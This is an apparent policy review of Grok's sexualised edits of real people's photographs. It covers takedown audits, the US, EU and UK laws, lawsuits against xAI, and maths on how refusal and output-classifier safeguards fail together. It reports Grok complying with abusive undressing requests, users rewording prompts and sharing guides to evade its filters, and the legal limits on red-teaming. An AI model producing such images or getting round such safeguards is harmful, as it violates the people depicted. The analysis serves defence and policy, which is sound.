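Data on reposts is also missing, and Fontana and colleagues recommend that future work study how these pictures spread. X could fill most of the gap by publishing how many views each removed picture had received and how many of those came from followers, recommendations and reposts. It could also keep Grok's pictures of real people out of recommendations, which would limit their reach without removing any harmless ones.

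### Design choices that slow spread

Instead of publishing a finished picture, a generator could send it as a private draft to the person who asked for it, who could then decide whether to post it from their own account. The delay would give them time to reconsider, and their name would be on the post. The name matters for penalties because X's written policy promises permanent suspension for the "original poster" of intimate media made or shared without consent, but Grok posts its pictures from its own account.

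If X had moved Grok's pictures into drafts in January, journalists and researchers would no longer have been able to see the abuse, but users could still have saved the pictures and sent them elsewhere. A network that adopts drafts therefore still needs to run its output classifier on every draft, and it should give independent researchers some access to the records.

The platform could also ask whoever posted a photograph for permission before anyone else's edit of it appears. This works best if silence counts as a refusal, because otherwise a woman who is asleep or has left the platform would lose her protection. Requests for sexualised edits could themselves become harassment, since she would learn from each one that a stranger wanted to undress her. The platform would do better to refuse those edits outright and ask permission only for ordinary ones.

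The poster's permission doesn't cover everyone in the picture. About 14% of the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues found had two or more targets. Some of those requests combined people from separate photographs, so a single poster could not have given permission for all of them.

The effect of a rate limit depends on what the platform counts. A cap on pictures per user would restrain people who make a great many. However, the nine most active abusers in the Delft sample averaged just under one confirmed case a day, so a cap of ten pictures a day might not have affected them, although the sample probably missed some of what they made. A per-user cap also does little when many people each make only one or two images. In the AI Forensics sample from the surge, about 8,500 users made 20,000 images, an average of fewer than three each.

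Limiting how many edits strangers can make of one person's photographs would work better against a crowd. For example, after the third request in an hour to edit a photograph, the platform could refuse further edits of it until a human reviewer had checked the thread. Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms look for repeated targeting of the same person.

Banning repeat requesters would help because a small number of people made so many of the requests. Bans work only if banned users stay off the platform, and Harlan and colleagues found that none of the seven platforms they studied explained how it would deal with a banned user who opened a new account. Techdirt reports arrests of people accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, some after X had reported them, and xAI sued a user in July 2026. Such cases are too slow and too few to deter thousands of requesters.

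None of these choices has a published trial behind it. The closest thing is X's subscriber limit, which sharply reduced the number of images.

### Two ways to report the same picture

In 2024, Li and colleagues ran an experiment on the removal of posts from X. They generated pictures of five invented women, checked with face recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person, and posted each picture ten times. They reported half of the posts as nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright infringement, with messages as similar as the two forms allowed, and tracked the posts for 21 days.

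| | Copyright report | Nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures reported | 25 | 25 |
| Pictures removed | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Accounts that posted them | All five temporarily suspended | No penalty or notice |
| Details X required | Name, email, street address, link to the original | Name, email, official ID |

X was clearly able to find and remove the pictures, since both groups contained the same ones. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the lead researcher, Qiwei Li, as saying, "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires platforms to act on a valid copyright notice, but in 2024 no federal law required them to act on a report of nonconsensual nudity.

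Legal pressure may not be the whole explanation. A copyright report includes a link to the original, which a moderator can check, while consent is much harder to verify. X's nudity form also asked for an official ID, which could have counted against the reports because the women pictured were not real. But X never asked for more information about those reports, as it had in an earlier test when the researchers sent a very short copyright report.

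The 25 copyright reports may also represent only five decisions, because X removed all the pictures of each woman within minutes of one another. If the same is true of the nudity reports, a split this complete would have a 2 in 252 chance (about 0.8%) of happening by luck, so the two routes almost certainly differed. The true removal rate for nudity reports is less certain. Since none led to removal, the rate was probably below about 11% if X made 25 independent decisions, but it could have been as high as 45% if X made only five.

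The copyright route is a poor substitute for a working nudity report. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so a woman can claim a selfie but not a picture that a friend took. X also passes the reporter's name, email and street address to the person who posted the picture, which could be dangerous if that person is a stalker or a former partner. A companion paper, *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), describes copyright law as ineffective for this purpose because its drafters meant it for copyright holders.

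### What platforms offer someone who reports

Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026 and recorded the screens, categories and promises a victim would see. This "walkthrough" method shows what the platforms offer but, unlike the audit, does not measure how often they remove anything.

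TikTok and X state that while a report is under review, reported content will disappear from the reporter's own feed but stay visible to others. The other platforms do not explain what happens to content during review. A woman who reports a Grok reply beneath her photograph may therefore see it vanish and think that X has removed it, while her followers can still see it.

X has defended limiting a post's reach as a compromise between leaving it up and removing it. Hiding a reported image from everyone during review would also be a compromise, and it would protect the victim much better.

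Victims also face more ordinary obstacles to reporting. X's policy covers pictures that were "taken or appear to be taken" without consent. This wording predates the current tools and does not mention images someone has created. No platform gave a clear timetable for decisions or a way to ask about them. X was the only platform that listed no outside support services. One victim who had repeatedly blocked her abuser on Reddit found that she could no longer report him. Harlan and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which more than half of the people who reported intimate image abuse got no response.

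Reporting systems may also be too small to handle reports of a built-in generator's images. X received 76,392 reports of nonconsensual nudity in the second half of 2024, or about 4,600 in an average 11 days. If 1% of the estimated 3 million sexualised pictures from the surge had each been reported once, X would have received 30,000 reports in 11 days. The actual number is unknown, because the latest transparency report available when Harlan and colleagues wrote ended before the surge.

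### Pictures that stayed online

On 15 January, the day after X announced its block on editing real people into revealing clothes, the Center for Countering Digital Hate rechecked the 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample. Engadget reports that 29% were still accessible on X. Most of these had been online for at least a week. Allowing for sampling error, the share of all such images still accessible was probably between 20% and 38%.

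These were the pictures X had the strongest reason to remove, since it said on 14 January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. The other 71% were gone, but the count doesn't show whether X or the users removed them, or how long they had been up.

The Delft data give a rough lower limit on the share of abusive pictures of adults that were still online when Fontana and colleagues analysed their sample. They confirmed 1,526 abusive pictures but could no longer retrieve the images in another 1,436 conversations. Even if all the missing images had been abusive, 52% of the abusive pictures in the sample would still have been online. The true share was probably much higher, because many of the missing images were presumably innocent.

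Removing a post does not always remove the picture. A social network usually stores the image file separately from the post, at its own web address, so the file stays online if the network deletes only the post. The Center found that images from removed posts were still accessible at their direct addresses, so anyone who had saved a link could open the picture and send the link to others.

The victim probably won't notice that the image is still online, because the post she reported is gone. To check, she would need to have copied the image's address before the post came down. A network can avoid this by deleting the file and any stored copies along with the post. Some image addresses on X stop working, as the missing Delft images show, but Engadget's article doesn't explain why these still worked.

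### The 48-hour duty

Since 19 May 2026, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* has required platforms in the United States to have a process for reporting nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". These duties apply to sites and apps that mainly host what their users post, so they cover X.

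The rule on copies addresses a weakness that Li and colleagues found while preparing their audit. They posted the same picture twice on X and reported one copy for copyright infringement. X removed only that copy, even when a single account had posted both. Platforms can now be expected to search for the second copy themselves, which hash matching makes fairly easy.

The word "identical" may not cover a cropped copy or a screenshot, and it plainly excludes a second edit of the same photograph, which needs its own request. The Act also covers only "intimate visual depictions", which may leave out many of the bikini pictures from January.

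The legal deadline for removing a picture starts when the victim reports it, so a woman who finds a picture a day after it appears may wait until the end of the third day for its removal. Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. A platform could therefore obey the law and still remove the picture after most of its eventual viewers have seen it. X takes an average of 20 hours to handle copyright reports, which suggests that a shorter deadline is practical.

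Platforms had mostly built the forms by the deadline. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three checks of 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May. The reviewers found some way to report fabricated intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. On X, the option appeared in the app under "Private or non consensual content". Bluesky required people to log in to report, which shuts out victims who have no account or who left because of the abuse. A separate review by a Cornell student found that advertisements for paid services could push the official forms down in search results.

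Li's main criticism is that victims still do most of the work of getting images removed. They have to search for the images, report each one, check whether it has been taken down, and start again when it appears on another site.

### False reports and wrongful removal

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the American helpline for victims, warned that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse", according to Harlan and colleagues. Someone could report a lawful picture as intimate and nonconsensual because they dislike the person who posted it. The platform then has two days to decide, and it faces a large fine if it wrongly leaves the picture up but has legal protection if it removes the picture in good faith.

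The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Indicator that these incentives all encourage platforms to remove posts. She expects people to use false reports against trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech. The Act does not require platforms to offer an appeal.

Meta's figures show that it already removes lawful sexual content on a large scale. Between October and December 2025, users appealed 894,000 of its decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta restored 750,000 of the items, or 84%. The 84% is not the error rate for all its removals, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The figures also cover every kind of adult content. Still, they suggest that appeals can correct many mistakes.

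Harlan and colleagues accept the risk and still want platforms to remove first and verify later, arguing that leaving an abusive picture up does far more harm than hiding a lawful one for a while. Reddit received 137,536 reports of nonconsensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. If it had hidden every reported item at once, it would have hidden about one permitted item for each one that broke the rules. Removing first is better if two days of exposure hurt a victim more than two days of absence hurt the person who posted a lawful picture, which is probably true for most pictures.

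The tradeoff could get worse once people learned that any report hides a post immediately, because malicious reports would then always work. A platform could limit this by quickly restoring posts hidden by mistake and ignoring reports from accounts that repeatedly file false ones. Mistakenly hiding a Grok picture also does less harm than mistakenly hiding a performer's photograph, since the performer may depend on the photograph for income.

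### The British equivalent and enforcement so far

In February 2026, the British government announced that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill to set a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images that victims flag. Harlan and colleagues describe the deadline as matching the American timetable. It would complement Ofcom's hash-matching measure.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the American duty. On 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or have no process for making them. A platform can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In the audit, X left 25 nudity reports unanswered. If each ignored request counted as one violation, ignoring that many could cost a platform up to about $1.3 million. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC also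 suggests that platforms give each request a tracking number and send the victim updates, which would address the silence many victims describe.

The FTC's first public targets were makers of nudification tools. It sent warning letters to 12 companies that appeared to have no removal process. It told them to comply immediately but said it had not formally determined that any of them had broken the law. In September, the FTC was still asking victims to come forward, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December.

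Pfefferkorn predicted in May that enforcement would be politically uneven and that platforms close to the administration, particularly X, might face few consequences. There are no lawsuits to compare, so it is too early to judge whether she was right.

An earlier study gives some reason for caution about what a law can do by itself. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) examined three forums where people make sexual deepfakes and, according to Fontana and colleagues, found that new American regulation did not suppress activity there. But the paper came out in February, before the removal duty began, and forums devoted to this material have less reason to cooperate than a mainstream network with advertisers.

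Repeating the audit of X would be the most direct test of the duty. The design would have to change, because the Act protects identifiable people and Li and colleagues used pictures of women who do not exist. Researchers would have to find adults willing to have fabricated nude pictures of themselves posted publicly for up to two days, or longer if X failed to remove them.

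## What the law requires of the generator and the platform

A duty to remove a picture starts only when the picture exists and somebody has reported it. Lawmakers can also act earlier, by punishing the person who asks for the picture or by making the company behind the generator responsible for preventing such pictures. The European Union has done the most to regulate these companies.

### The EU's ban on nudification

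Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that make nonconsensual sexual imagery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

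The ban applies differently to providers, who release an AI system, and deployers, who use one. A provider may not release a system intended to make this material, such as a nudification app. It also may not release a general-purpose generator if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

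A company can therefore offer an editor capable of drawing nudes, as long as its safeguards are good enough. In *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul Weiss advises makers of image generators to filter their training data and use classifiers on both requests and outputs. The online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* says that generators already on the market get no exemption.

The ban came late in the negotiations. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include it, and the Council and the Parliament each added a version. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the addition as rushed and argues that lawmakers should have used the Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices.

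### Which safeguards are enough

The regulation's introductory text gives examples of suitable measures. The table sorts them by the point at which they act.

| When the measure acts | Examples in the regulation |
|---|---|
| Training | Data cleaning, refusal training |
| Request | Safe prompt design, prompt guardrails, usage restrictions |
| Finished image | Output controls, content classification and filtering |
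| After misuse | Abuse detection, a way to report content and have the company act on it |

The examples don't include face matching or hash registries, though the list is not exhaustive. Separately, tools intended to make intimate pictures of real people need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A box in which the user promises that everyone has agreed probably isn't enough, because the person depicted has no part in ticking it. AlgorithmWatch's Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, had asked for a mandatory consent request whenever a system depicts a real person, but the final text is much narrower.

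Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the chance of it. The regulation sets no maximum evasion rate. A court or regulator would probably compare a generator with its competitors. In the Reuters test, Grok usually complied with prompts that its main competitors refused, and a provider with that record would struggle to argue that its safeguards are state of the art.

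Providers also have to plan for users who try to get around the safeguards, unless doing so takes significant technical modification. Rewording a request doesn't, so providers have to expect it. Retraining an open model on pornographic pictures probably counts as a significant modification, and the provider of the original model may not be responsible for the result.

After release, the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. If the provider controls access through a platform or website, this can include following up on individual cases. A network with a built-in generator can do this more easily than most providers because it knows which accounts make the requests. A provider that left repeat requesters' accounts active would be ignoring misuse it could see.

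The Commission has not decided how to interpret these terms. On the day the ban took effect, it opened a consultation on draft guidelines that runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). It also asked Google, Apple and Meta whether nudification apps were spreading through their services and what they had done about it.

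Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is whichever amount is lower, so a nudification site that takes in €1 million a year could be fined at most €70,000. That may not deter a profitable site, but the ban also makes it illegal to keep offering the tool in the EU.

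### Why the ban misses most bikini pictures

The regulation defines intimate parts as including the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, bare buttocks and bare female breasts. It expressly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show neither these parts nor sexually explicit activity. A picture that puts a stranger in a bikini is therefore normally outside the ban, even if she finds it humiliating.

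This excludes much of what people made with Grok around New Year, though some pictures with sexual poses or see-through fabric would count. The public account typically refused nudity, so it might have passed the ban's test while producing huge numbers of sexualised pictures. The separate Grok app and website would have been less likely to pass, because people made far more explicit pictures there.

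The narrow definition is easier to enforce and lets shops keep offering virtual swimwear fittings. But under it, a company can obey the ban and still permit most of the abuse seen on X.

The ban doesn't cover edits of pictures that are already intimate if the edits don't increase the exposure or change the sexual activity shown. Brightening such a picture or replacing its background is therefore allowed. Face swaps are less clear-cut. Putting a woman's face on an existing nude photograph doesn't expose any more of the body, but it does create a picture that appears to show her intimate parts. Treating face swaps as banned fits the purpose of the ban better, and the final guidelines could confirm this.

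The user who makes the request may also be outside the Act. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". A person at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph could claim this exemption, although national criminal law may still apply. Someone who makes the picture in a public reply on X has a weaker claim. The EU's highest court has held, in a data protection case, that publishing information to an unlimited number of people online is not a purely personal activity. It is unclear whether courts will apply the same reasoning to the AI Act.

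Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strictest platform rules apply only to the largest services. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Some of the 50 were named only in search records or beside links to nudification tools. The researchers found manipulated pictures still online of eight members, all women. They want the ban to cover sites that direct visitors to nudification tools, and the misuse of openly available models.

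### The Digital Services Act and Grok

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, applies to all of X, including its image generator. The largest platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

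The abuse that followed X's December edit button was foreseeable, because users had already been tagging Grok to undress people. According to Bouchaud's summary, X's risk reports don't mention Grok by name, but X may have assessed the feature in another document.

In January 2026, the Commission opened formal proceedings that include this question. The case was still unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has. The existing law addresses the bikini pictures better than the new ban in one respect, because its risk assessment must also consider effects on fundamental rights and gender-based violence, which don't depend on whether a picture shows particular body parts.

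DSA cases can take years. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports preliminary findings about scam advertisements in a case that began in April 2024. Meta can now inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. An earlier case against X, about its paid check marks and access to its data, moved faster, reaching preliminary findings in seven months and ending in a €120 million fine after two years. The Grok proceedings had lasted more than ten months by early December.

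The Digital Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for enforcing the AI Act against AI built into very large platforms. Enforcement starts from the platform's DSA risk assessment, its measures to reduce risk and its independent audits, but the Commission's AI Office can still investigate under the AI Act. Officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. X could therefore refuse to let the Commission use evidence from the Grok proceedings in a case under the new ban, and officials would have to collect it again.

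The DSA doesn't apply to standalone nudification apps, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. The DSA probably doesn't cover the standalone Grok app either, but the AI Act ban applies to both.

In March 2026, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making nonconsensual nude images in the Netherlands and set a daily penalty for non-compliance. The Dutch organisation Offlimits had brought the case.

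### Britain: users, toolmakers and platforms

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. These offences took effect in February 2026. The ban on requests matters for built-in generators because the user writes an instruction and the software makes the picture. British law also defines an intimate image more broadly than the EU ban does. The definition can include body parts covered only by underwear or visible through transparent clothing.

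The government announced in December 2025 that it would also criminalise making or supplying nudification tools. An offence aimed at tools designed for nudification would apply to the people who run nudification sites, but it would apply to a company like xAI only if it also covered general-purpose editors that fail to prevent the same edits. The EU dealt with this by assessing the editor's safeguards.

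Platforms' duties come from the Online Safety Act. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content, prevented people in the UK from encountering it, and removed it quickly. Ofcom is also examining whether X updated its assessment before making a significant change to the service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

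In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service in this case, because the Act covers only some chatbots. The table compares how the European and British laws apply to X and to that service.

| Law | Grok inside X | Separate Grok app and website | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | Covered | Covered | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
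| EU Digital Services Act | Covered | Probably not covered | 6% of turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covered | Image creation outside Ofcom's investigation | £18 million or 10% of revenue |

Platform law therefore gives regulators the most power over images in public replies, which reach the victim's acquaintances fastest. It gives them the least power over the app, where people made the most explicit images.

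### American law and the suits over Grok

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* makes it a crime to knowingly publish a forgery of an adult but not to make one, so a man who nudifies a colleague's photograph and keeps the result commits no crime under it. That distinction matters less on X, where making and publishing happen together. But because Grok's account posts the picture, a prosecutor would have to establish that the user who requested it was the one who published it. It would also be difficult to prove that xAI knowingly published a particular picture that its software posted automatically.

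The Act sets no safety standard for image generators, so people who want to hold xAI responsible for the design of its tool have to rely mainly on other laws.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, xAI's owner, on 23 November 2026. Private suits began much earlier. In January, the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok had made sexualised pictures of her. Her claims include that Grok was a defective product, unreasonably dangerous in its design, and that it was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community in general. These remain allegations.

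A design claim usually depends on whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. Refusals by competing systems and the drop in sexualised pictures after X tightened its rules are useful evidence for plaintiffs. The company could answer that strict filters block many innocent requests and that users were responsible for what they asked for.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. X can invoke it when a user uploads a picture made with another tool. The protection is much weaker for a picture made by X's own generator, because the law doesn't cover content that the service itself helped to create or develop. A defendant could argue that the user's instruction was the real source of the picture, but plaintiffs have the stronger argument, since the user typed only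 a short instruction and the generator drew the body.

xAI responded to St. Clair by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute there. This was a dispute about where the case belonged, not about whether the pictures were lawful. Nor does xAI's July suit against a user, which concerned abuse material, answer the claim that the tool was badly designed, because a user and a company can both be at fault.

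The financial risk is large enough to affect the company's decisions. Clubic reported in June, before the two states sued, that SpaceX had estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

### Whether developers may test their safeguards

The EU ban requires providers to show that their safeguards work, but testing them against sexual images of children may itself be a crime.

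The regulation partly resolves this conflict. Its ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a lawful reason to act. The introductory text includes legitimate red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system's safeguards, and checking whether a system complies with the ban. But because the defence depends on national law, a test that is lawful in one member state could be a crime in another, so a company that tests in several countries would need to check the law in each.

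There is no equivalent passage for pictures of adults, but testers need one less because the ban covers identifiable people who have not consented, and developers can test with invented faces or volunteers. The AI Act also generally excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market. Testing a live product with photographs of strangers is riskier, and a researcher could not be sure that a good purpose would be a defence.

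In November 2025, the British government proposed letting approved AI developers and child protection organisations test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The proposal would also let them check protections against extreme pornography and nonconsensual intimate images. Requiring approval reduces the chance that abusers will pose as testers, but it could also exclude independent researchers.

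American federal law has no comparable exemption for AI testing. A person charged with possessing child sexual abuse material has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This defence does not cover producing the images, and a useful test would need hundreds of attempts. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to close this gap.

Developers can still test part of the system without making illegal pictures. They can disconnect the generator and send forbidden requests only to the refusal check, to measure how often requests get past it. This carries much less legal risk because no image is made. Testing the output classifier is harder because it needs a finished picture. A developer can test separately whether the classifier recognises sexual content in pictures of adults and whether it recognises children in ordinary photographs. Good results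 on both would be encouraging, but the classifier could still fail on pictures that combine the two, which the law treats most seriously.

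## What gets through when the safeguards are combined

An abusive picture reaches an audience only if every safeguard in its path fails, so the safeguards' evasion rates multiply. The expected number of views of abusive pictures is

*V* = *N* × *b* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *v*

*N* is the number of requests, *b* is the base rate, *m*₁ is the evasion rate of the refusal step, *m*₂ is the evasion rate of the output classifier, and *v* is the average number of views per published picture. The classifier receives only the pictures that the refusal step let through, so *m*₂ must be its evasion rate on those pictures, which may be much higher than its rate on abusive pictures in general.

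Suppose users send a generator a million requests, and 5% of them, or 50,000, are abusive. If a refusal step misses 20% of the abusive requests, 10,000 get through. If an output classifier then misses 24% of the resulting pictures, 2,400 abusive pictures remain, and if it misses 60%, 6,000 remain.

If a company tested both safeguards on the same collection of abusive examples, found evasion rates of 20% and 24%, and multiplied them, it would predict 2,400 pictures even when the real number was 6,000.

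### Why the failures coincide

Some abuse is hard for both safeguards to recognise. In the made-up table below, 40,000 of the abusive requests are for plain nudity and 10,000 are for borderline pictures, such as a stranger in tighter or thinner clothes.

| | Plain nudity | Borderline | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Refusal step misses | 5% | 80% | 20% |
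| Left after refusal | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Output classifier misses | 12% | 72% | 24% of all 50,000 |
| Left after both | 240 | 5,760 | 6,000 |

If the classifier examined pictures from all 50,000 requests, it would miss 24%. Within each group, its failures are independent of the refusal step's. But the refusal step stops nearly all the requests for nudity, so four-fifths of the pictures that reach the classifier are borderline, and it handles those badly.

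A shared policy can cause the same problem. If a company's rules forbid only nudity, both safeguards will let bikini pictures through even when they work as designed.

OpenAI's April figures allow a rough test of real safeguards. In the ordinary mode of its image generator, the prompt check missed 156 of 685 forbidden pictures and the image check missed 87. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both. In fact, 27 did, about a third more. OpenAI's prompts covered many kinds of forbidden picture, so the overlap could be larger for borderline sexual edits.

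Users also share workarounds, and Clubic reported in June that guides to getting around Grok's restrictions were circulating publicly. A request that gets past both safeguards for one user will probably work for others until the company fixes the gap. Retries would also raise the total. If everyone whose request failed tried once more with the same odds, the version of the example that leaves 2,400 pictures would leave almost 4,700.

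Another safeguard helps most if it relies on different evidence from the existing ones. A third model that looks for sexual content would probably be unreliable on the same borderline pictures. Checking whether the person requesting an edit also posted the photograph would stop many of the pictures that the first two models miss, because that check doesn't depend on how sexual the result looks.

### Adding safeguards or narrowing the feature

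Hash matching, removal and posting limits mainly reduce *v*, the number of views. Suppose each of the 6,000 pictures gets 100 views in its original post and 50 more through copies, or 900,000 views in total. The next table makes one change at a time. The figures are illustrative except for the 22%, which is the share of images that verified users made before X limited Grok's public account to subscribers.

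| Change | Abusive pictures users receive | Views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 900,000 |
| Output classifier misses 30% instead of 60% | 3,000 | 450,000 |
| Hash matching blocks half of the copies | 6,000 | 750,000 |
| Removal prevents a fifth of the views of the original post | 6,000 | 780,000 |
| Paid access leaves 22% of the requests | 1,320 | 198,000 |
| Private output, which one in five users then posts | 6,000 | 180,000 |
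| No editing of photographs of people, with a 2% miss rate | 120 | 18,000 |

Even a perfect hash registry would leave two-thirds of the views in this example, because it can't affect the original post. A better classifier reduces views of both the original and its copies, but a company may not know how to halve the classifier's evasion rate on borderline pictures. The safeguards in the last three rows narrow the feature, so they do not depend on recognising sexual content.

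#### Private output

When output is private, the generator still makes all 6,000 pictures. Some users who don't post theirs will send them to friends or use them to threaten the person depicted, and the view count doesn't measure most of that harm.

#### Paid access

The table assumes that paying users make abusive requests as often as everyone else. If people who want such pictures are more willing to pay for them, the reduction will be smaller.

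Payment also identifies users, but the abuse on X continued after the subscriber limit. Penalties usually come too late to help the victim. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) describes xAI's July lawsuit over pictures of adults and children that a man had allegedly already made.

#### No editing of photographs of real people

This restriction has the largest effect in the table because a model can find a person in a photograph far more easily than it can judge whether an edit is sexual. The figure of 120 is correct only if every abusive request starts from a photograph, so sexual pictures of celebrities made from text alone would add to it.

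The restriction also blocks more innocent requests than any other safeguard. If 40% of the 950,000 permitted requests were edits of photographs of people, the generator would refuse 380,000 innocent edits to prevent 5,880 abusive pictures, or about 65 refusals for each picture prevented. That is worthwhile only if one abusive picture does more harm than 65 wrongful refusals. Forbidding only edits of other people's photographs would reduce the number of wrongful refusals, since users could still edit pictures they had posted themselves.

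A company can also withdraw a feature completely if it runs on the company's own servers, as Meta did in July with the tool for putting other Instagram users in pictures. Models that people can download are much harder to withdraw. Cui and colleagues found that users of the forum 4chan had shared 1,451 models for making sexual content. Almost all were on one archive, where 63% of the models were still available after being deleted from the site that first hosted them.

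### Whether the abuse moves elsewhere

Restricting one generator achieves less if its users go to another. Suppose a restriction prevents *K* pictures that would each have received *v* views. The people behind a share *d* of those pictures turn to another service, where they get a picture with probability *s*, and each picture made there receives *w* views. The restriction then prevents a net *K*(*v* − *dsw*) views, so displacement cancels the benefit only if *dsw* is at least as large as *v*.

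In February 2018 Reddit banned a group with more than 90,000 subscribers that made fake sexual images of celebrities. Many of its members moved to the website MrDeepFakes, which grew into the largest forum of its kind, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. They argue that closing one tool or site at a time fails because search engines, app stores, payment companies and other services keep the rest running.

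#### Three forums after a new law and a closure

MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* estimates the combined effect of the two events on 4chan and two unnamed sites.

Cuevas and Ribeiro estimated how active each sexual deepfake section of a site would have been without the two events. They used a synthetic control, a mixture of the site's other pornographic sections weighted to closely match the deepfake section's activity before 28 April. The estimated effect is the gap in activity between the deepfake section and the synthetic control over the next 23 weeks.

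| Section | Average change in weekly posts | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |

To get the *p*-values, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the events had affected it, and ranked the results. The 4chan comparison had only ten sections, so its *p*-value could not be lower than 0.1.

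The results are good evidence that the law's passage and the closure did not suppress activity on these sites, but much weaker evidence that the two events caused the increases. Activity on site A began to diverge from the comparison in March, before the House voted, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. Comparing deepfakes with a mixture of ordinary pornography also can't account for AI tools getting better or more popular, which would have raised the number of deepfakes anyway. On site B, the only clear increase was in a category that could include pictures of invented people.

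A simple move from one site to another doesn't explain the increase either. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while site A alone gained 737 a week. Unless MrDeepFakes was busier near its end, or some people who had only looked at its videos started posting elsewhere, most of the increase must have come from new activity.

The data end in September 2025, before the surge on X. They cover people who already used forums for sexual material, whereas many of Grok's users could request an image just by replying to a post.

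#### Requests on 4chan

People who turn to a forum may find sexual images and videos made with AI. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 of them in posts collected from a 4chan board for adult requests over 41 days from 27 January 2026. A classifier labeled 55.8% of them as showing people who were not celebrities, and it was right on 88 of the 100 images the researchers checked.

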